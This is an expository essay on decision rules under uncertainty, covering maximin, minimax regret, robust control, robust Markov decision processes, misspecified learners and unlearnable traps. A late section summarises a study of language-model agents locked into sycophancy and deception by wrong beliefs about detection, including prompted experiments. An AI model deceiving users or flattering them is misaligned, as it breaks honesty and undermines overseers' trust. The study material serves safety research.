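The guarantee requires the player to choose the coin at random. A player who always inspects coin 1 also averages 3.67 under equal weights, but pays 9 whenever coin 1 is the odd one. Savage notes that, with a fixed prior, choosing at random among options never has a higher expected value than choosing the best of them, so a Bayesian has no need to randomise.

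### An algorithm built on a hostile prior

Computer scientists use this connection to design learning algorithms. *An Adversarial Analysis of Thompson Sampling for Full-information Online Learning* (Terenin and Negrea, 2025) studies a learner who follows the advice of one of N experts in each of T rounds. In each round, an adversary who knows the learner's strategy sets the experts' rewards within fixed limits, and the learner then sees all the rewards. The learner's regret is the total reward of the best single expert in hindsight, minus the learner's own total. The smallest worst-case regret that any learner can guarantee grows in proportion to √(T log N). With 100 experts, that is about 0.02 times a constant per round over 10,000 rounds, and about 0.002 times the same constant per round over a million.

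The learner uses Thompson sampling, which means choosing each action with the probability that it is the best one under the learner's current beliefs. Unusually, the prior covers the adversary's future moves. In each round, the learner adds up each expert's rewards so far, simulates the remaining rounds by drawing from the prior, and follows the expert with the highest combined total.

Terenin and Negrea choose as their prior an imaginary adversary that gives every expert the same expected reward in the next round. For example, the adversary could toss a fair coin for each expert in each round and award +1 or −1. Every learner has the same expected regret against such an adversary, which is how far the luckiest expert pulls ahead on average, so no learner can guarantee less. They then split the learner's regret against the real adversary into the regret expected under the prior and an excess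 caused by the real adversary behaving differently. With a bell-curve version of the prior, they show that the excess is of no larger order than the expected regret, whatever the real adversary does, so the algorithm achieves the best possible rate. They extend the method to a continuum of experts, such as one for every number between 0 and 1, if similar experts earn similar rewards.

So a learner can hold a prior that nobody believes and still have a guarantee that holds in every environment in the set. This lends some support to Yudkowsky's claim, in his exchange with Steinhardt, that when a frequentist algorithm works there should be a Bayesian explanation of why. But the designers chose the prior to get the guarantee. The guarantee is also relative to the experts, so if they all give bad advice, the learner does badly too. It also depends heavily on the learner never losing more than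 a fixed amount in a single round and always being able to continue to the next.

### Objections to the worst-case rules

Savage's simplest illustration of minimax regret is a bet at even odds, with a stake of 1. Refusing the bet has a regret of 1 if the event happens, and accepting it has a regret of 1 if the event doesn't. The rule is to toss a fair coin and accept on heads, which reduces the largest regret to 1/2. Someone following the rule would do this however likely the event was, whether it was rain in April or snow in July. By the 1972 edition, Savage had lost faith in the rule and listed minimax rules among the "ill-founded" devices of frequentist statistics.

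Savage had thought even less of maximin applied directly to utility, because it could lead someone to ignore even extensive information. Suppose the farmer adds hail as a possibility, and hail leaves a value of −10 whatever is in the field. Every crop now has the same worst case, so a maximin farmer has no reason to prefer one to another, or to look at a perfect forecast of rain. Hail makes no difference to a farmer who minimizes maximum regret, because no choice could have done better in a hail year. Sadler (2015), in *Minimax and the value of information*, notes that Parmigiani suggested in 1992 that minimax regret shares maximin's flaw.

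The economist John Harsanyi (1975) argues against maximin with an example in *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality?* Someone can take a dull job in New York or an excellent one in Chicago, but has to fly to Chicago to start it. Maximin compares only the worst outcomes, which are a dull job in New York and death in a plane crash, so a maximiner stays in New York however unlikely a crash is and however good the Chicago job is. If the dull job is worth 0, the excellent one 1 and death −100,000, a Bayesian, who maximizes expected utility, flies as long as the chance of a crash is below about 1 in 100,000. Harsanyi adds that someone who took maximin seriously could never cross a street or drive over a bridge. In his view, maximin leads to sensible choices only when maximizing expected utility would lead to the same ones.

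Harsanyi's example depends on what counts as an environment. He treats "the plane crashes" and "the plane lands" as two separate environments. If the traveller knows the accident rate, the crash can instead be treated as a chance event within a single environment. V then averages over both outcomes, and a maximiner flies. Harsanyi also assumes that nobody who stays in New York can die there. If death in New York is included as a possibility, both jobs have the same worst case and maximin no longer favours either. The objection is strongest against people who treat every remote possibility as a separate environment, even when they have good data on how often it happens.

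Minimax regret has a different weakness. Adding an option nobody chooses can change the choice between the others. For example, the farmer's choice between rice and millet could change once melons become available, even if the farmer doesn't plant them, because melons thrive in a dry year and rot at a large loss in a wet one.

| Crop | Wet year | Dry year | Largest regret without melons | Largest regret with melons |
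|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rice | 6 | 0 | 3 | 6 |
| Millet | 1 | 3 | 5 | 5 |
| Melons | −6 | 6 | not offered | 12 |

Without melons, the farmer plants rice. Once melons are on offer, the best possible result in a dry year rises from 3 to 6, which doubles the regret of planting rice, so the farmer switches to millet. If the farmer can divide the field, the offer still reduces the share of rice, from five-eighths to one-quarter, and the farmer still plants no melons. A Bayesian who gives a wet year a probability above 3/8 prefers rice to millet whether or not melons are on offer.

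It would be natural to look for a better rule that also does without probabilities. Milnor (1951), in *Games Against Nature*, a memorandum for the RAND Corporation, approached the question by listing properties that such a rule ought to have, and in the version published in 1954 John Milnor showed that no rule has them all. Gustafsson gives a short proof of a similar result, using five conditions:

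- Adding an option does not change how the others rank.
- If two options differ only in that the payoffs in two states have changed places, and neither state is the more probable, the options are equally good.
- Splitting a state into two identical states changes nothing.
- An option that is never worse than another, and better in some state, is preferable.
- If x is at least as good as y, and y is at least as good as z, then x is at least as good as z.

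Suppose option X yields 2 in the first state and 1 in the second, while Y yields 1 and 2. They are equally good because only the order of their payoffs differs. Suppose we then split the second state in two and add an option Z.

| Option | First state | Second state, part one | Second state, part two |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Y | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Z | 2 | 2 | 1 |

X and Y are still equally good, since neither splitting the state nor adding Z should matter. Y and Z are also equally good, because they differ only in that the payoffs in the first and last states are swapped. So X and Z are equally good. But Z is never worse than X and is better in the middle state, so the conditions contradict one another.

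Maximin fails to distinguish X from Z because both have a worst case of 1, while Laplace's equal weights change when the state is split. Gustafsson concludes that every plausible rule for deciding without probabilities depends on how one divides up the states, so the usual complaint against Laplace's rule also applies to its rivals. Someone who has probabilities avoids the contradiction. If the first state has probability 1/2, each part of the second might have 1/4, and exchanging different payoffs between states of unequal probability changes the expected value. X and Y then have an expected value of 1.5, and Z has one of 1.75.

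### Guarantees for people who disagree

The frequentist reply is that probabilities are useful only if they are good ones. In Steinhardt's comparison, a typical frequentist result assumes that at least one model in a stated class predicts well, and guarantees that the method will do almost as well as that model. The Bayesian result assumes that the data came from the prior, and guarantees that no other method does better. The Bayesian guarantee is stronger, but Steinhardt thinks its assumption very rarely holds. Bayesian methods often work anyway, which suggests to Steinhardt that they rely on some other assumption that nobody has spelled out.

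Steinhardt's main example is a gambler who sees other people's bets before each horse race. With an online learning algorithm, the gambler is guaranteed to do nearly as well over many races as the best of the others, even if there are a billion of them and the results are rigged. The bound on how far the gambler can fall behind grows with √(log N), where N is the number of other people, so going from a hundred people to a billion only slightly more than doubles it.

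A guarantee of this kind can also satisfy people whose priors conflict. Suppose the farmer has two advisers, one certain of a wet year and the other certain of a dry one. If the farmer plants only rice, the second adviser expects a loss of 3 compared with the best crop. If the farmer plants only millet, the first expects a loss of 5. If the farmer plants five-eighths of the field with rice and the rest with millet, each expects a loss of 1.875, and any other split would leave one of them expecting a larger loss. Savage similarly interpreted minimax regret as a compromise for a group that has to act together. This interpretation makes the trouble with the melons less puzzling, because a new option may appeal to some members of the group and so change what counts as a fair compromise.

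Yudkowsky doubted that guarantees based on past good behaviour would help with an advanced AI. Suppose an AI tries to maximise smiles, and throughout its training it does so by making people happy. Once it is capable enough, it covers the universe with tiny smiling faces, and the guarantees would not have prevented this. Yudkowsky's rough alternative was a Bayesian AI that learns what people want and asks its programmers when it is unsure. Steinhardt, who argued the other side, also had the AI ask for help. He sketched an online learning algorithm with an extra action, "query programmer", that has a small fixed penalty such as 0.001.

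Steinhardt conceded that no method can guarantee anything without assumptions, since for all anyone knows, moving a speck of dust might blow up the universe. Assuming that some computer program of limited length produces the world's responses is not enough, because for any program that fits everything so far, a slightly longer one fits equally well and attaches an enormous penalty to the next action. A Bayesian gives the longer program less weight, but Steinhardt thinks this does not deal with the problem. The lower weight does let the agent act when the penalty is moderate. If each extra bit halves a program's weight, a program 20 bits longer has about a millionth of the weight, but a penalty more than about a million times the possible gain would still stop the agent. Both standards therefore need some limit on how bad a single action can be.

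### From personal choices to the choice of an agent

These arguments mostly concern people deciding for themselves. Designers also make a decision when they choose between designs for an agent, so Savage's postulates and the sure-loss argument apply to that choice. They do not require the agent itself to have consistent beliefs, or any beliefs, as Russell and Subramanian showed with their mail sorter. The agent's inconsistency matters to the designers when somebody can exploit it. A person who loses 1.50 on a pair of tickets will probably notice and stop, but if a million copies of an agent each buy the same pair, they lose 1.5 million in total.

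The complete class theorem applies well to designers, because they have no reason to install a policy if they could install one that does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. But their machine must be able to run the better policy, and the designers need to know how both policies perform in each environment. A farmer with three crops can work this out in a few lines of arithmetic, but nobody can do the calculation for a language model with internet access, so its designers can seldom tell whether their design is dominated.

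Harsanyi's objection to maximin is weaker when designers know how often a component fails, because they can include the failures as chance events within each environment, and maximin then allows a small risk for a large enough benefit. For hazards with no known rate, a Bayesian needs a probability that the designers may have to make up. The objection is stronger for capable agents, which can do so many things that a long enough list of environments will almost certainly include one in which the agent causes a disaster. Maximin then rules out building the agent, unless leaving it unbuilt has an equally bad worst case.

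The melon problem is worse for designers than for farmers, because a farmer chooses from a seed catalogue while a team chooses from whatever designs it has thought of. Adding a reckless design that would do very well in one environment changes the team's regrets. This can change its choice between two sensible designs, even though nobody would install the reckless one. Terenin and Negrea's learner avoids this because the experts it competes with are fixed in advance. A team that uses regret could do the same by agreeing on the reference policies before it compares designs.

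The comparison between the two standards depends most on whether the agent faces an opponent. The weather does not respond to what a farmer plants, but people who want to misuse an AI system can study it and look for inputs on which it fails. Suppose the farmer thinks a wet year has a probability of 0.9, plants only rice and expects a yield of 5.4. Then a rival who wants the harvest to fail gains control of the water supply and learns what the farmer has planted. A field of rice now yields 0, a field of millet yields 1, and the maximin field yields 2.25. By the farmer's own beliefs, the maximin field is now the best choice, because the probability of drought depends on what the farmer plants. Mixing now helps a Bayesian too, since Savage's argument against it assumed that the probabilities do not depend on which act the person chooses.

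## What does an optimal agent promise if its designers' model is wrong?

The farmer who expected 5.4 from a field of rice did the arithmetic correctly but used a model of the world that had no rival in it. Designers can make the same kind of mistake, so they need to know what optimality under their own beliefs implies about the real world. There is one general bound, and its proof takes two lines.

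### A bound from the prior

Suppose the designers' prior gives the true environment a weight of w. Under the agent's policy, a catastrophe has probability ε when averaged over the whole prior. Let C(e) be the probability of catastrophe in environment e. No term in the average is negative, so

ε = Σ w(e) · C(e) ≥ w · C(true environment),

and therefore C(true environment) ≤ ε/w.

Suppose w is 2⁻²⁰, the weight of a 20-bit program if each bit halves the weight. If ε is 10⁻⁹, the true probability of catastrophe is at most about 0.001. If ε is 10⁻⁶, the bound is about 1.05, which is uninformative because every probability is at most 1. The designers cannot tighten the bound without knowing more, because the probability of catastrophe may be zero in every other environment in the prior, in which case all of ε comes from the true one.

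The bound holds for any policy, and optimality helps only by limiting ε. Suppose doing nothing is worth 0, the best possible result is worth 1 and a catastrophe is worth −L. A Bayes-optimal policy is worth at least 0 and at most (1 − ε) − εL, so ε is at most 1/(1 + L). In the panel example, L is 100 and each environment has a weight of one half, so a Bayes-optimal agent presses the bad button with probability at most 2/101, or about 2%, whichever button is bad. If the true environment has a weight of only 2⁻²⁰, the designers must rate a catastrophe about a billion times worse than the best result is good before optimality alone guarantees that its true probability is at most 0.001.

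Without realizability, the true environment has weight w = 0, so ε/w gives no bound. Designers can try to recover one by assuming that some environment in their set is nearly right. If that environment has weight w and gives every event a probability within δ of the true one, the true probability of catastrophe is at most ε/w + δ. But δ has to cover events over the agent's whole run. If the model leaves out a hazard that has a one-in-a-million chance of occurring at each step, δ is at least 0.63 over a million steps.

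### An optimal controller with almost no margin

Control engineers learned in the 1970s that their standard optimal design, the linear-quadratic-Gaussian (LQG) controller, can fail badly when its model is slightly off. The design assumes that the system responds linearly, that random disturbances and sensor errors follow a bell curve, and that costs grow with the square of deviations and of control effort. Under these assumptions, it has the lowest expected cost of any controller. Its estimator works out the likely state of the system from noisy readings, and its feedback rule acts as if the estimate were exact. Bernhardsson and Åström's *Control System Design* lists the controller's advantages, including simple formulas and an absolute standard of performance, and notes its use in aircraft and the space programme, where good models were often available.

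An optimal controller that can measure the state exactly, and so needs no estimator, has a guaranteed safety margin. The system stays stable as long as the actuator, the part that carries out commands, has at least half its modelled strength, with no upper limit. *Guaranteed margins for LQG regulators* (Doyle, 1978) shows that no such margin is guaranteed once the controller relies on an estimator.

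Doyle proved this with a system that has two state variables, x₁ and x₂:

rate of change of x₁ = x₁ + x₂ + disturbance

rate of change of x₂ = x₂ + m·u + disturbance

The command is u, and the sensor measures x₁ with some error. The actuator's strength is m, which equals 1 in the model. Without control, the system diverges from zero.

Let the cost be 60(x₁ + x₂)² + u², and let the disturbance and sensor error have intensities of 60 and 1. Doyle's formula gives a feedback gain of 2 + √(4 + 60) = 10, and the estimator's gain is also 10. The controller therefore sets u to −10 times the sum of its two estimates, and it corrects each estimate at a rate of 10 times the difference between the actual and predicted sensor readings.

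To find out whether the system and controller settle down together, we look for motions that grow or shrink like e^(st). The possible values of s are the roots of

s⁴ + 16s³ + 66s² + [16 + 200(m − 1)]s + [1 − 100(m − 1)] = 0.

At m = 1 the left side equals (s² + 8s + 1)². All its roots are negative, so every deviation dies away. When m exceeds 1.01, the last term is negative, so the left side is negative at s = 0. It is positive for large s, so it must have a positive root, which means that deviations can grow without limit. At m = 1.02 the deviation doubles about every 16 units of time, and at m = 1.1 about every 4. The loop is also unstable if the actuator is more than about 7% too weak.

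If the controller could read x₁ and x₂ exactly, the same feedback gain of 10 would work for any m above 0.2. The estimator removes nearly all of this margin because it predicts the effect of each command assuming that m is 1. With gains f and d, the loop becomes unstable once m exceeds 1 + 1/(fd). Both gains are always above 4 in this family of problems, so the upward margin is below 1/16. The margin shrinks as the designers put less weight on control effort or assume larger disturbances, although engineers had often considered both changes ways to make a design less sensitive. Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare (2010) tell students that a controller may work very well at an actuator strength of 1 and be unstable at 0.9 or 1.1, and advise them to use the time the formulas save for checking.

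This controller meets the standard of designer-belief optimality only if its designers are certain that m is exactly 1. Designers who gave even a small probability to m = 1.02 would calculate an infinite expected cost over an unlimited run and choose a different controller. Engineers assumed m = 1 because it made the problem solvable. In practice, designers often have to replace their beliefs with a model they can solve, and optimality under that model does not guarantee anything about performance under nearby models.

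### Guarantees against a bounded error

H-infinity control, which George Zames introduced in 1981, starts from a limit on how wrong the model may be and relies on the small-gain condition. If the true actuator strength in Doyle's system is 1 + Δ, the error acts like a second device in the loop that multiplies the command by Δ and adds the result to the actuator's output. The rest of the loop responds to this extra signal by changing the command. If the rest of the loop amplifies any signal by a factor of at most γ, each trip round multiplies the extra signal by at most γ|Δ|. The small-gain condition is that γ|Δ| is below 1. The signal then shrinks on every trip, and the loop is stable.

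The largest amplification over all frequencies is the H-infinity norm, which gives the method its name. For Doyle's controller, γ is 100, reached when the push is constant, so the condition guarantees stability for errors below 1%. This bound matches the true limit for an actuator that is too strong, but is lower than the 7% limit for one that is too weak. Unlike the calculation with a fixed m, the condition also covers errors that change over time.

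An H-infinity designer looks for a controller with a small γ. Even without a full search, one can see the trade by changing a single number in Doyle's controller, the gain with which the estimator corrects x₂:

| Gain for correcting x₂ | Largest amplification γ | Actuator strengths that keep the loop stable | Average cost if m = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 (optimal) | 100 | 0.93 to 1.01 | 8,000 |
| 19 | 10 | 0.72 to 1.10 | about 13,600 |
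| 40 | 3.2 | 0.51 to 1.31 | about 31,800 |

Raising the upward margin from 1% to 10% increases the average cost by about 70% if the model is right, and a margin of 31% quadruples it. Other controllers may provide the same margins at a lower cost, but none can have a cost below 8,000 at m = 1, because the optimal controller has the lowest possible cost there.

Engineers set the limit on Δ from tests of the equipment, often with a separate limit for each frequency. The guarantee covers every error within the limit, whatever its probability, but not kinds of error the engineers left out, such as a sensor that sticks.

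### A price on departures from a reference model

In economics there is seldom a test bench to supply such a limit. Hansen, Sargent and colleagues (2006), in *Robust Control and Model Misspecification*, consider a decision maker who has one reference model p and fears that the data come from some distorted version of it, q. They measure the distortion by relative entropy, D(q‖p), which is the average of log(q/p) when q is true. It is zero if the two models agree and grows as data make them easier to tell apart. In one version of the problem, an imaginary opponent chooses q but pays for distorting the model:

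choose π to maximise the minimum over q of [expected utility of π under q + θ · D(q‖p)].

The number θ sets the penalty for distortion. A very high penalty leaves the agent close to an ordinary Bayesian, and a low one brings it close to maximin.

Suppose the panel's designers believe that button A is good with probability 0.999, so pressing it has an expected utility of 0.899. At θ = 100, the opponent's best choice is to raise the probability that A is bad from 0.1% to about 0.27%. Pressing A then scores 0.83, and the agent presses it. At θ = 20, the opponent raises that probability to 13.5%, the score falls to −1.9, and the agent presses nothing. If the reference model is right, the agent gives up 0.899 in expected utility by not pressing A.

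Because the score is a minimum over all q, it guarantees that a policy's true expected utility is at least the score minus θ times the relative entropy between the truth and the reference model. Performance can therefore get worse only gradually as the model gets worse, whereas the loss of Doyle's controller becomes infinite just past 1%.

Designers can choose θ, or an equivalent cap on D, by asking which models their data cannot rule out. *Robust estimation and control under commitment* uses relative entropy to define a "cloud of models" that are hard to distinguish statistically from the reference model. The more data the designers have, the smaller the cloud can be.

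This measure of distance has a serious gap for catastrophes. If the reference model gives an event probability zero, any model that gives it a positive probability is infinitely far away, so the opponent can never choose that model. The robust calculation therefore leaves out any catastrophe that the designers thought impossible. If they instead gave it a probability of one in a billion, a cap of 0.1 on the relative entropy would let the opponent raise that to about 0.7%.

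Hansen and Sargent's later paper *Risk ambiguity and misspecification* separates doubt about the prior over a family of models from doubt about the models themselves. The distinction matters for the ε/w bound because a poor prior gives the true environment a small w, which weakens the bound, while a family that omits the true environment sets w to zero, which leaves no guarantee. Doubt about the prior leads naturally to credal sets, which replace the prior with a set of probability distributions.

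### Transition probabilities estimated from data

A Markov decision process is a model of repeated choice in which the next state depends only on the current state and action. For example, a machine may be new, worn or broken, and its owner decides each week whether to repair it. Someone who knows the transition probabilities can find the best policy by working backwards from the end. But the probabilities are usually estimates based on records, and the best policy can be very sensitive to errors in them.

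In a robust Markov decision process, each state s and action a has a set P(s, a) of possible distributions over the next state. Iyengar (2002), in *Robust dynamic programming*, and Nilim and El Ghaoui, in *Robustness in Markov Decision Problems with Uncertain Transition Matrices*, whose full accounts appeared in journals in 2005, showed that one can still work backwards:

v(s) = maximum over a of the minimum over p in P(s, a) of the expected value of [reward + v(next state)].

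This is maximin, and it guarantees an expected total reward of at least v for every model in the set.

The recursion requires what Iyengar calls rectangularity, the assumption that nature's choice of distribution in one state and action places no limit on its choices elsewhere. Iyengar uses an urn to show how the assumption can misdescribe a problem. The urn holds 30 red balls and 60 that are blue or green. Someone draws a ball, announces whether it is green, and reveals its colour later. The probability of red is 1/3, whatever the mix of blue and green.

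Suppose between 15 and 45 balls are known to be blue. Under rectangularity, the worst case can combine one number of blue balls for the announcement with another for the final colour. The probability that the ball is not green is lowest with 15 blue balls, at 1/2. The probability that a ball that is not green is red is lowest with 45, at 30/75. The product is 0.2, so a robust agent values a prize for red at three-fifths of its true value. Iyengar thinks rectangularity often suits problems with a fixed end, because the unknowns at different stages are usually separate. The assumption is more doubtful, in Iyengar's view, when the agent returns to the same state while the unknown probabilities stay fixed.

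*On the Complexity of Robust Markov Decision Processes and Bisimulation Metrics* (2026) explains that weaker assumptions make the agent less pessimistic but the calculation harder. According to *Dual Formulation for Non-Rectangular Lp Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2025), the problem is strongly NP-hard even for convex sets if the form of the set is unrestricted, so nobody expects a fast general algorithm. With rectangular sets, the extra computation is modest. In Iyengar's tests with 500 states, the robust calculation took about twice as long as the ordinary one.

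The set usually comes from data. Iyengar includes every distribution p whose relative entropy from the observed frequencies f, D(p‖f), is below a threshold that shrinks as the number of observations grows. If a machine breaks in 10 of 1,000 weeks, the 95% set includes weekly breakdown probabilities up to about 1.7%. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2010) likewise builds a region that contains the true parameters with probability 1 − β, then finds the policy with the best worst case over that region. The resulting guarantee is frequentist, meaning that in at least a fraction 1 − β of possible data sets, the policy performs at least as well as its calculated worst case.

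The order of the two distributions in the relative entropy matters for events nobody has seen. If the machine has not broken down in 1,000 weeks, the only breakdown probability in Iyengar's set is zero, since any other value is infinitely far from the observed frequency. Nilim and El Ghaoui also describe a likelihood region, which uses D(f‖p) instead and, with the same threshold, admits breakdown probabilities up to about 0.19%. If designers use Iyengar's set and have never observed a catastrophe, their guarantee covers only models in which a catastrophe has zero probability.

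Iyengar compared robust and ordinary policies on randomly generated problems in which a decision maker watches a process and chooses when to stop. At 95% confidence, the robust policy earned about 15% less than the ordinary policy if the estimated probabilities were right, but its worst-case value over the set of probabilities considered was more than 2.5 times as high. The two policies differed in only a few states, which may explain why the loss was so small. Iyengar called these experiments preliminary, and the loss would presumably be larger in problems where caution requires a different action in almost every state.

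### Learners that settle on the wrong answer

If an agent's model leaves out the truth, more data can make the agent more certain of something false instead of correcting its designers' mistakes. Suppose an agent considers only two possible failure rates for a component, 1% and 40%, while the true rate is 10%. After 100 uses with 10 failures, the evidence favours 1% over 40% by about 3,600 to 1. A Bayesian learner tends towards whichever model has the smallest relative entropy from the truth. Here that is the 1% model, so the agent becomes almost certain of a failure rate that is a tenth of the true rate.

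Even a prior that spreads its weight over a very rich class of distributions can fail. Persi Diaconis and David Freedman proved this in 1986 for the simple-looking problem of estimating a quantity from repeated measurements whose errors follow an unknown symmetric distribution. Their prior puts some weight near every such distribution, by one common measure of nearness. Yet for certain true distributions, a statistician who uses it grows ever more confident of wrong values as data accumulate.

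With uncountably many possibilities, the exact truth has zero weight, and weight near the truth helps only if distance is measured in the right way. A theorem Lorraine Schwartz published in 1965 guarantees learning of the error distribution in such problems if the prior puts positive weight on every neighbourhood of the truth, as measured by relative entropy. Diaconis and Freedman's prior fails this condition because it generates only distributions concentrated on separate points, which are infinitely far from a smooth one by that measure.

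An agent also influences the data it learns from. *Epistemic Traps* (Xu, Qu and colleagues, 2026) applies a theory from economics to agents whose actions produce evidence that supports a wrong model. Its first example is sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with users who are mistaken. Users approve with probability p_S if the agent agrees with them and p_H if it corrects them. The agent wants approval, but it models both probabilities with a single parameter θ, assuming that agreement wins approval with probability θ and correction with probability 1 − θ.

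Suppose users approve of agreement 60% of the time (p_S = 0.6) and of correction 90% of the time (p_H = 0.9). An agent that always agrees sees 60% approval, sets θ to 0.6, infers that correction would be approved only 40% of the time, and keeps agreeing. An agent that always corrects sees 90% approval and also has no reason to change. If both rates are below 0.5, the agent switches back and forth, because whichever action it takes looks worse than the other. In this model the agent reliably settles on correcting users only if p_H > 0.5 > p_S. An agent that knew both rates would correct users whenever p_H > p_S.

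The threshold of 0.5 comes from the assumption that the two rates add up to 1. If the agent assumed that they add up to 1.4, the threshold would be 0.7. The agent that always agreed would then infer an approval rate of 0.8 for correction, try it, see 90% approval and stay honest. Changing the threshold therefore changes which rewards are safe, but not the general conclusion that a wrong model can keep an agent in a harmful habit even when a better habit would bring more reward.

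The second example is deception. Deceiving brings 100 if it succeeds and −100 if someone catches the agent, while honesty brings 10. Deception is worthwhile if the probability of being caught is below (100 − 10)/(100 + 100) = 0.45. Suppose the agent can only represent probabilities of being caught from 0 to 0.1. Even if it is caught nine times out of ten, its estimate never rises above 0.1, so it keeps deceiving, expecting 80 each time but receiving −80 on average.

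Xu and colleagues conclude that deception depends on the range of possible beliefs rather than the size of the penalty, but in their own formula the threshold also depends on the penalty. If the penalty for being caught is 1,000, the threshold falls to 90/1,100, or about 0.08. An agent that deceives and learns that the probability of detection is 0.1 then expects a payoff of −10 from deceiving, so it stops. The larger penalty therefore ends the locked-in deception, but it doesn't guarantee honesty. The agent could return to deception if its belief drifted back towards zero while it was honest, because honesty produces no evidence about detection.

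The experiments tested the theory on six language models from 2024 and 2025. In the sycophancy experiment, each model chose between agreeing and correcting for 50 rounds and could see its last ten results. The models were mostly honest when p_H was high and p_S was low, often stayed with one choice, whether agreeing or correcting, when both were high, and switched most when both were low. This fits the theory, but a simple rule of repeating a choice after a reward and switching after a failure would produce much the same pattern.

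The deception experiment is weaker evidence because Xu and colleagues set the models' beliefs by instruction. Models prompted to be overconfident about escaping detection deceived almost every time, even as detection became certain. This may mainly show that the models followed the prompt, and it does not establish that training gives a model such a fixed range of beliefs.

Xu and colleagues propose calling a system safe only if no unsafe action is optimal under any belief that its own behaviour could sustain. This standard is a worst-case guarantee over the beliefs an agent might come to hold. In the deception example, the agent meets the standard if it can never believe that the probability of being caught is below 0.45. Models prompted to be pessimistic almost never deceived, even when detection was impossible. Such pessimism does not change with evidence, unlike that of agents that plan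 for the worst hypothesis their data have not yet ruled out. It also relies on the agent holding a false belief, so designers must be sure that this belief does no harm in its other decisions. Xu and colleagues suggest building the limit on beliefs into the network's architecture or its pre-training data, but their experiments tested only the prompts.

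## Can an agent learn safely when some mistakes are permanent?

The agent that always agreed with its users could have found its mistake by correcting them once, at the risk of losing one round of approval. Other experiments can do far more harm. An agent that deletes the only copy of a database to see what happens will learn the result only after the data is permanently lost.

### When learning works

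Learning theory scores an agent over a long run of steps, each with a reward between 0 and 1. A reward t steps ahead counts γ^t times as much as one now, where the discount factor γ is below 1. Multiplying the total by 1 − γ keeps utility between 0 and 1. The closer γ is to 1, the more patient the agent is, and the less it loses by experimenting in its first steps. *An Introduction to Reinforcement Learning for Understanding Infra-Bayesianism* (2025) defines a class of environments as learnable if some family of policies, one for each γ, has regret that goes to zero in every environment of the class as γ approaches 1.

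Suppose one of the panel's two buttons, A or B, gives a reward of 1 at every press, the other gives 0, and the agent can keep pressing. The agent can try A first and switch permanently to B if A gives 0. At worst it loses one step's reward, so its regret is at most 1 − γ, which is 0.01 at γ = 0.99 and 0.001 at γ = 0.999. The two possible environments, one where A gives the reward and one where B does, therefore form a learnable class.

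A trap is an action that irreversibly loses the agent a large share of its long-run value. For a fixed discount factor γ, there is no sharp line between a trap and a recoverable mistake. If a mistake wipes out all reward for 1,000 steps, an agent with γ = 0.999 loses up to 63% of its utility, but one with γ = 0.99999 loses about 1%. The loss from a true trap does not shrink in this way as γ approaches 1.

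Most of the theory leaves out traps. In *Delegative Reinforcement Learning*, the alignment researcher Vanessa Kosoy (2019) notes that most known regret bounds either divide time into episodes or assume that there are no traps. She avoids both assumptions by letting the agent hand some decisions to an advisor. In *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) think that assuming there are no traps may have misled the field. A method designed for bell-curve noise often does only slightly worse on real noise, but a method designed for a world of reversible mistakes may fail catastrophically in the real one.

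If a class of environments is learnable and countable, and the prior gives every environment in it some weight, then the regret of the Bayes-optimal policies goes to zero in every environment as γ approaches 1, even though these policies only maximize average performance over the prior. *Proof Section to an Introduction to Reinforcement Learning* proves this by contradiction. Suppose that in some environment with weight w, the Bayes-optimal regret is at least r > 0 for values of γ as close to 1 as we like. At those values, the average regret over the prior is at least w·r. But the average regret of the policies that learn the class goes to zero, so for some such γ they do better on average than the Bayes-optimal policy, which is impossible. The prior of a patient agent therefore has to include every environment in the class but doesn't have to be especially good, though a small w can make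 learning slow.

### One press decides

Now suppose the agent's first button press permanently determines its rewards. In environment X, pressing A first brings a reward of 1 at every step forever (heaven), and pressing B first brings 0 forever (hell). In environment Y, the buttons are swapped. In both environments, an agent that presses neither button within a minute also goes to hell.

Until the first press, the agent sees the same things in both environments, so any policy presses A in time with the same probability a in X and Y, and B with the same probability b. The best policy for each environment earns 1, so the regret is 1 − a in X and 1 − b in Y. The two regrets add up to 2 − (a + b), which is at least 1 because a + b is at most 1, so the regret is at least 1/2 in at least one environment. This holds for every γ, so no family of policies has regret that goes to zero in both. The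 pair is therefore not learnable, and neither is any class that contains it, such as the class of all computable environments.

Bayes-optimality is still well defined here. An agent that gives X a probability of 0.6 presses A and expects 0.6, the best expectation possible under those beliefs, but in Y this action sends it to hell.

A trap is unlearnable when the agent has no safe way to find out about it in advance. The option to abstain does not make the pair learnable. If abstaining yields 1/2 at every step, an agent that always abstains has regret 1/2 in both environments, however patient it is. Adding a sensor solves the problem if the agent has time to use it. If each reading is wrong one time in ten, independently, and the agent follows the majority of nine readings, it presses the wrong button with probability about 0.0009. At γ = 0.9999, the delay adds about the same amount of regret,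 for a total of about 0.002. A more patient agent can reduce this further by taking more readings.

Kosoy points out that whether a situation counts as a trap also depends on how one divides the uncertainty between which environment the agent is in and chance within that environment. If a fair coin inside the environment decides which button leads to heaven, there is only one environment, no policy has an expected value above 1/2 in it, and pressing either button has zero regret. The agent faces the same danger, but it no longer counts as a trap. Harsanyi's plane crash example raised the same difficulty for maximin.

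### What a bad prior can do to a Bayesian

Because the class of all computable environments is not learnable, a Bayesian agent is not guaranteed to overcome a bad prior over that class. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) shows how badly the prior can affect AIXI, the ideal agent that gives some weight to every computable environment. Environments with shorter programs get more weight, so AIXI's weights depend on the programming language used to describe the environments. The choice of language matters little for pure prediction, where it changes the number of errors by at most a constant, but Leike and Hutter prove that no such bound holds for AIXI.

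The construction starts with any computable policy π, however bad, and any ordinary universal prior. It then defines an environment that behaves exactly as the ordinary prior predicts while the agent follows π, but gives a reward of 0 forever once the agent departs from π. The new prior gives this environment a weight of 1/(1 + ε) and divides the remaining ε/(1 + ε) among all the environments in their old proportions. At ε = 0.01, those weights are about 0.9901 and 0.0099.

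As long as the agent follows π, the two parts of the prior predict the same observations, so no evidence shifts weight from one to the other. If the expected reward from following π from now on is more than 0.01 under the ordinary prior, then following π is worth more than 0.01 to the agent. Departing from π is worth at most 0.0099, because it can yield reward only if the hellish environment is not the true one. So the agent follows π and never finds out whether the hellish environment is the true one. Leike and Hutter call this kind of prior dogmatic. In a task with a reward for each correctly predicted bit, a dogmatic prior can keep AIXI following a policy that gets one bit in three right, which is worse than guessing at random.

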